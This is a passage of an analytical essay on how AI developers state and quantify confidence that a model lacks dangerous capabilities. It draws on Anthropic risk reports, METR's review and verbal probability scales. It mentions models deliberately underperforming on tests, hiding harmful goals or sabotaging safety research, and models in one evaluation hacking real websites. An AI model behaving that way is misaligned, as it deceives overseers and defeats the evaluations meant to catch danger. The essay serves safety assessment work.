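The fall to 34% happens because the worst-case prior contains only one safe possibility, a success rate of exactly 1 in 10,000. A model with that rate should have succeeded about five times in 50,000 independent runs, so after so many failures, correlated runs become the better explanation. The additional failures do not make the model more dangerous. A developer can avoid the fall by defending a belief in a much lower success rate, but needs evidence for that belief from somewhere other than the runs. The rate does not have to be zero, because one in a billion gives almost the same results for any feasible number of runs.

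Even a very small doubt about whether test results are independent can greatly weaken the conclusion they support. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, software passes 100,000 tests. If the assessor is certain that the results are independent, they can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 21,000. If they assign a 0.35% prior probability to positive correlation, they can be 99% confident only that the rate is below 1 in 10.

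For safety software, the tests might be correlated because they are all too easy, or because the program that checks the results misses some failures. Capability tests have the opposite problems. The tasks might be harder than a real attack, a tool might not work, the scoring script might reject correct answers, or the testers might not have found the prompt that brings out the ability. A model that deliberately underperformed would do so in every run. Any of these could make a capable model fail 50,000 times.

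More runs under the same conditions cannot remove these doubts. With *θ* at 75%, a ceiling of 99% requires *φ* to be below about 0.8%, and a ceiling of 99.99% requires *φ* to be below 1 in 13,000. After a few thousand runs, a developer would therefore learn more by changing the tools, prompts, tasks and testers than by repeating the same test.

Salako and Zhao also found that a few failures can eventually leave an assessor more confident than a perfect record would, because tests with mixed results cannot be perfectly correlated, although this takes far more testing. Similarly, if a model succeeds twice in 50,000 attempts, the developer at least knows that the test can register a success. The developer can get part of this reassurance by checking that a skilled person can solve the tasks with the same tools. That check would reveal a broken tool, but it would not reveal weak elicitation.

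The method assumes the system stays the same from one test to the next, so it cannot support a claim about a successor model. Salako and Muhammad also stress that its conservatism is relative. The worst case is the worst one allowed by the stated beliefs and the chosen statistical model, either of which may be wrong.

### Objections and replies

The best-known criticism of confidence calculations is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016). It examined 12 proposals, according to Rushby (2017). Graydon and Holloway knew of little evidence that any of these techniques would give trustworthy results when working engineers used them. Supporters usually presented an example with a plausible answer instead of running an experiment or checking past cases. The calculation by Barrett and colleagues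 is also an example, with hypothetical inputs.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these problems because it applies probabilities only to arguments that have already passed a logical check, and because its rules are cautious. These safeguards may prevent absurd results, but they do not show that claims rated at 95% are true 95% of the time. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves attach little significance to the absolute values. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practising engineers, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one a positive view. The present evidence does not justify treating a total from either rule as a real probability. This criticism applies much less to simple counts of test results, which do not depend on a long argument.

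The sum of doubts includes only the doubts that somebody thought of, so it can be far too optimistic despite its reputation for caution. A developer can add an entry for unlisted doubts and estimate it, for example, by counting how often outsiders find a serious flaw after internal review. Barrett and colleagues mention a missile defence system in which external reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch. If outsiders had found comparable flaws in 3 of a developer's last 20 cases, the entry should start at about 15%. The developer could then claim at most about 85% confidence in a new case before outside review, however strong the listed evidence was.

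The product rule assumes that the components of a safety case fail independently, but they often depend on the same people and budget. When every component must hold, correlated errors make the overall confidence higher than the product rule gives. Seven components at 99% give about 93% if their errors are independent and 99% if all seven would fail together. When one argument is meant to back up another, correlation lowers the overall confidence, as in the example of the two studies. A developer that cannot estimate the correlation can report the whole range instead of a single figure, such as 93% to 99% for the seven components.

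Developers have an incentive to report low risk, and small changes to the inputs can produce whatever total they need. Raising each of seven components from 98.3% to 99.3% lifts their product from 89% to 95%, and no outsider could prove that any of the seven changes was wrong. This can happen without dishonesty. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research showing that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

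A developer can reduce the problem by having outside critics set the inputs before anyone calculates the total. Barrett and colleagues compare these critics to the prosecution in a trial, whose bias offsets that of the defence. Scoring the estimate later also helps, if the developer cares about its record and people eventually learn whether the claim was true. Developers face the same temptation with verbal ratings, which give others less to check.

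**Disagreement among forecasters.** The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts of whether an AI event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median probability was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, the median expert gave 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. An inability claim depends on how capable AI models are, so a tenfold difference between scenarios makes a single number hard to justify. But replacing the number with a word like "low" may hide disagreement that is just as large. A developer should publish the individual estimates and the scenario behind each one, as well as the average.

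### Numbers that a developer can defend

Suppose that a developer has run 3,000 tests and wants to report its confidence without overstating it. It could make three statements:

- The model failed all 3,000 runs of the listed tasks, with the listed tools and a budget of 50 million tokens per run.
- If the runs were independent and had the same chance of success, the model's success rate under those conditions is below 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence.
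- Five named assessors, two of them from outside the company, put the chance that a well-equipped attacker could use the model for the real task at between 2% and 15%, with an average of 6%.

The first is a frequency, which anyone with access to the model and the tests can check. The second is a bound under stated assumptions. Its arithmetic is beyond dispute, so critics can focus on whether the runs were independent. The third is a set of personal probabilities, which are the only figures of the three that concern *q* and also the least certain.

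Developers most easily mislead people by presenting the 95% from the second statement as confidence that the model is safe. That figure accounts for chance in the test results but not for broken tools, weak elicitation or tasks unlike a real attack. The assessors had to consider all of these, so their average doubt of 6% can reasonably exceed 5% even after a perfect test record.

If the claim has a 6% chance of being wrong, and a wrong claim carries a 1% yearly chance of harm, the added risk is 6 in 10,000 a year, six times the looser tolerance. The estimate is rough, but it gives the developer a reason to add safeguards or delay the release. If an assessor instead put the chance of error at 1 in 10,000, the developer should ask what record supports such precision, since neither test results nor past forecasts could.

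## When should inability claims rest on qualitative judgment?

Developers usually avoid these difficulties by describing risk in words. In its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic considered whether Claude Opus 4.6's own actions, such as tampering with safety research, might contribute to a later catastrophe. It called the risk "very low but not negligible" and gave no probability.

### The case for words

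Anthropic had to combine several kinds of evidence that have no common unit. It argued that its usual training rarely produces models with consistently harmful goals, that its tests found no such goals in Opus 4.6, and that the model could not have hidden them, which is the only inability claim of the three. The evidence included simulated scenarios, monitoring of how staff used the model, experience with earlier models, and the trouble researchers had deliberately training a subtly misaligned model. Anthropic considers none of the three claims sufficient by itself, but thinks together they make such goals very unlikely.

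To turn this into a number, an assessor would have to decide how much less likely sabotage becomes when, say, researchers struggle to produce a deceptive model deliberately. Evidence that already looks numerical doesn't help much. Anthropic asked an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, to score each of its training environments from 0 to 100 for how strongly it might encourage a model to seek power or influence. None scored above 18, excluding a few where the scoring failed, but nobody knows what probability of sabotage a score of 18 implies.

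An assessor could instead start from the historical record. No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale that concerns Anthropic. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a traditional formula for such records, the chance that the next case is the first failure after *n* cases without one is

$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

If the assessor counts only the ten models most like Opus 4.6, the answer is about 8%. With a hundred language models it is about 1%, and with ten thousand software releases of all kinds it is about 0.01%. The facts about Opus 4.6 are the same each time, and the assessor can't determine from them which comparison is right.

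A numerical estimate may also suggest agreement that does not exist. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a wider assessment from the same month, states that the company has no consensus on how likely automated research is to cause major, lasting shifts in the global balance of power.

Written reasons can include information that a score leaves out. When Anthropic tested how much Opus 4.6 helps people with dangerous biology, the model made critical errors that led to unworkable laboratory protocols. A biologist who knows what the errors were can judge whether a competent attacker would have caught them, but one who knows only how many there were cannot.

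These are good reasons not to publish a precise figure. But an assessor who writes "very low" has still compared the model with something, and readers cannot tell what that was.

### After the models outgrew the tests

Developers rely on judgment most when tests can no longer show that a model lacks a capability. Opus 4.6, for instance, had passed most of the tests Anthropic used to rule out a model's ability to replace one of its entry-level researchers. It scored 0.613 on one internal set of research tasks, just over the limit of 0.6, and came close to the maximum on most tasks in another. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff impressions and its survey of 16 employees, and rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low".

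Anthropic had designed the tests as early proxies, so passing them did not prove that the model could do the job. Staff also reported that it could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself. But the company had replaced a limit fixed in advance with a judgment made after it saw the results, and such a judgment is harder for outsiders to check.

Anthropic's later documents depend on judgment too. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the company's revised policy is based less on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. In May 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond its most capable model. Such a comparison lets a developer reuse an earlier assessment, but any mistake in that assessment carries over.

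By August Anthropic had a stronger internal model, called Model 2, that it did not plan to release. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that the company was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

Anthropic had also begun using a harder test, CoBench, which measures how many real problems from the company's past work a model can diagnose. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's commentary on the August document, Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Outsiders can again follow a number, but the 85% figure is a judgment that nobody can check until a model reaches it.

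### An outside review of "very low"

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's February rating claim by claim. METR agreed with the rating but thought Anthropic's evidence did not establish it.

| Anthropic's claim | METR on the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at or very close to full automation of research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
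| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
| The risk would also be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

METR's main concern was the staff survey. On the key question, whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, the lowest available answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% and one who thought it was 0.1% would have ticked the same box. Even if 16 employees had all chosen "unlikely", their average estimate could have been anywhere from zero to almost 50%.

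METR suggested adding an option below 1% or letting people enter any percentage. This would make a large practical difference because, in the earlier example, a 1% doubt just meets the tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year, while a 40% doubt produces a risk 40 times the tolerance.

The wording may also have led employees to give lower answers. The survey's title named the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and a heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR was also worried about the one-sided follow-up, since employees might feel more pressure to be reassuring in a conversation than in a survey. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in this case, but Anthropic had given it only summaries of the conversations.

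METR also doubted that staff could judge such questions accurately, because of its own trials with programmers. In its early 2025 trial, programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. This suggests that the answers from Anthropic's staff could be far off, although it gives no reason to think they underestimated Opus 4.6, since the programmers had overestimated AI.

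Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument. METR pointed out that progress could speed up dangerously without full automation if AI took over all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for automation in other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence comparing the fields.

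METR's review exists in two versions, and METR recommends the original, which covers Anthropic's report as first received. In that version, METR objects to Anthropic's statement that none of the 16 employees believed the model met the threshold. One of the five people Anthropic contacted again had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing answer. METR dropped this objection from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the statement.

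METR accepted the "very low" rating because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. Its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that it had done so. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only the original report. The rating may well have been right, but some of the evidence that persuaded METR appeared only after the release. A developer cannot use such evidence to justify a release in advance, and a model that stays inside the company, like Model 2, has no record of public use.

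An argument from a clean record also assumes that someone would have noticed a problem. Anthropic made this kind of argument in its sabotage report, reasoning that harmful goals in earlier models would probably have produced warning signs. thezvi objects that Anthropic later found a serious problem only by looking back through old records. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and three incidents involved hacking real websites.

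Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, but it made no redactions. METR hopes to limit such powers to redactions in the future.

### How low is "very low"?

METR and Anthropic agreed on the words "very low", but neither gave a number, so they may have had different probabilities in mind. Intelligence analysts had the same problem in 1951, when an American estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65%. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that when he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

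Defining the words helps only partly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) ties its phrases to ranges, so that "very unlikely" means a probability below 10%. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked people what probabilities sentences from an IPCC report were intended to convey. Participants' answers tended to be closer to 50% than the official ranges, even when they could consult the definitions. Participants understood the phrases better when the sentence included the numerical range.

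Readers of AI risk reports may take "very low" to mean a higher probability than the developer intended. If the developer means 1 in 10,000 and a reader understands 5%, their interpretations differ by a factor of 500.

Official scales also disagree with each other, and they were not made for probabilities as small as the ones safety cases need:

| Phrase | IPCC | US intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|
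| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Lowest category | 0–1% ("exceptionally unlikely") | 1–5% ("almost no chance") |

A 1 in 100 chance of being wrong and a 1 in 10,000 chance fall into the same IPCC likelihood category, although they can lead to opposite decisions about a release.

"Very low risk" is also ambiguous, because it could describe the chance of catastrophe or the chance that the model has the capability. Suppose an inability claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the yearly chance of catastrophe if it is wrong is 0.1%. The risk of catastrophe is then 5 in 100,000 a year. A developer could reasonably call that very low, but a reader might conclude that the model almost certainly lacks the capability, when there is a 5% chance that it has it.

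### Ratings that change their meaning

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to thezvi, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. A reader seeing only the two ratings could not tell whether Anthropic's estimate had risen or its confidence in the estimate had fallen. thezvi doubts the ratings have any strict definition and would lean towards "medium".

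The rating for automated research is even harder to follow. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), another blogger's commentary, says it stayed at "low". The summary table in Anthropic's February report rated this risk "very low", but the report's text called it "low for the time being". So whether the rating rose depends on which February wording is used for comparison.

A developer's claim that a model is "below the threshold" becomes weaker if the threshold is raised, even though the wording of the claim stays the same. In August Anthropic also reworded its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A model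 could give attackers significant help without replacing an expert, so it could cross the old threshold and stay below the new one.

After discovering an eleven-month gap in the filters that block weapons questions, Anthropic also revised its February rating of the risk from known biological and chemical weapons, changing it from "very low" to "low". That rating depended on safeguards as well as capabilities, and the company deserves credit for publishing the correction. But because the ratings have no numbers, nobody can tell whether the original estimate was wrong by a factor of two or a hundred.

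For the same reason, nobody can score a verbal rating. Suppose a developer makes twenty claims that it calls "very unlikely" to be wrong, and two turn out wrong. If the phrase means below 10%, two errors is about what one would expect. If it means below 1%, the chance of two or more errors is under 2%, and the developer's judgment deserves much less trust. A developer that never defines the phrase can choose the more flattering meaning afterwards.

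### What defenders of judgment can reply

A supporter of verbal ratings can answer that numbers don't stop a developer from moving its standard. METR publishes time horizons in hours and minutes, yet they changed when it replaced its task suite. The public could see the effect because METR measured older models on both suites. A developer that reports in words can likewise rate the same model under the old and new wording and publish both results.

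Defenders can also point out that METR was able to criticise Anthropic's argument in detail without a probability from the company, because Anthropic had written out its reasoning and shared the survey questions. A bare figure such as 99% would have given METR less to work with. This is a strong argument for publishing reasons, but a developer can publish a figure with them.

The objection that numbers are falsely precise is partly testable. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested it in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), using nearly 900,000 forecasts from a tournament on world politics. Rounding the forecasts to broad categories like those intelligence agencies use made them less accurate, so the finer distinctions had contained real information. However, the answers to these questions could be checked within months or a few years. The study gives little reason to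 believe someone who distinguishes 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000 for an event that has never happened.

Readers may also trust a number more than they should. Goemans and colleagues avoided numerical limits partly for this reason. Developers can reduce this risk by reporting a range, such as "between 1% and 10%", which is as imprecise as an estimate in words but makes the imprecision clear.

### Making a judgment easier to check

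The simplest improvement is to give each probability phrase a numerical range and print the range every time the phrase appears. The IPCC and American intelligence agencies have defined their phrases numerically, whereas Anthropic's February summary contains no ranges. The EU's Code of Practice also allows signatories to use words alone. For inability claims, a useful scale would need several categories below 10%, because many decisions depend on differences in that range. It would also have to apply to the chance that the claim is wrong, separately from the chance of harm.

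A developer can rate the strength of its evidence separately from the likelihood of an event. The IPCC bases its confidence ratings on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees, and American intelligence analysts report their confidence separately from the event's probability. Anthropic came close to this in February when it rated the danger from novel weapons as low "but with substantial uncertainty". In both the automated-research review and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR separately assessed whether the developer had presented its information adequately and whether the reasoning was sound.

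The strength of the evidence behind a probability estimate can matter for a release decision, as well as the estimate itself. Suppose one developer has extensive evidence that its inability claim has a 2% chance of being wrong. Another also estimates 2%, but only because it thinks there is a 90% chance that the true figure is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is about 19%. If both have to decide today, they face the same risk. But if a week of testing could show which of the two figures is right, the second developer has much more to gain from waiting. With a separate rating for evidence, outsiders would know when to ask for a delay.

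An inability claim can include conditions that end it. METR's November forecast covered a fixed period and no longer applied if there was an exceptional breakthrough. Anthropic's (2025) pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 stated the conditions under which its analysis would also cover a later model. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not, so Anthropic could not simply extend its earlier conclusion to those two models.

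Anthropic's February condition for automated research was looser. The company would have to make its risk reports more comprehensive if it became less confident "for any reason" that Opus 4.6 lacked the ability. This covers every kind of new evidence, but only Anthropic can say whether its confidence has fallen. A developer could also tie its claim to events that outsiders can observe. For instance, the claim could expire after three months, or earlier if anyone uses the model to solve one of the listed tasks or a new tool doubles the model's time horizon. The general condition would still be useful as a backup, since nobody can list every relevant event in advance.

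### Acting when inability is in doubt

A developer can also decide in advance to add safeguards once it can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, without waiting for proof that the model is dangerous. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for weapons assistance. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

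In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because, as Axios reported, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. By early September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had identified Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level. Had OpenAI waited for proof, it would have taken its extra precautions several weeks later. This single case cannot show how often such precautions turn out to be unnecessary.

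Anthropic has applied the principle unevenly. With Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage report for every more capable frontier model, to avoid relying on subjective judgments about whether a model had crossed the automated-research threshold. It wrote one for Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the model was below that threshold. But when it had substantial doubts about whether Opus 4.6 was below its next threshold for weapons, it released the model under the existing level of protection and promised further research and better tests.

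The phrase "cannot rule out" needs a limit on how little doubt can justify its use. Taken literally, it applies to almost every model, since tests never eliminate the chance of error. If a developer may decide case by case how much doubt is enough, it can invoke the phrase only when safeguards are cheap.

The risk tolerance can set the limit. In the earlier example, a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year allows at most a 1% chance that the inability claim is wrong. If outside assessors' estimates of that chance range from 2% to 15%, the developer should add safeguards whoever is right, because every estimate is above 1%. If the model cannot manage even the first steps of an attack and every estimate is below 0.5%, the developer can reasonably rely on inability. Rough judgment is enough in both cases because more precision would not change the decision.

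If the estimates range from 0.2% to 5%, the decision depends on which assessor is right, and calling the risk "low" would hide the disagreement. The developer should run a test that could show which estimate is closer, or add safeguards while it investigates. The 1% limit is itself rough because the chance of harm from a capable model is also uncertain, so estimates just below it deserve the same caution.

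A risk tolerance of 1 in a million allows very little doubt about whether a model lacks a dangerous capability. No panel of assessors could be that certain about a model anywhere near the dangerous level. A developer that accepts this tolerance would have to treat inability as unproven for every such model and put safeguards in place before release.
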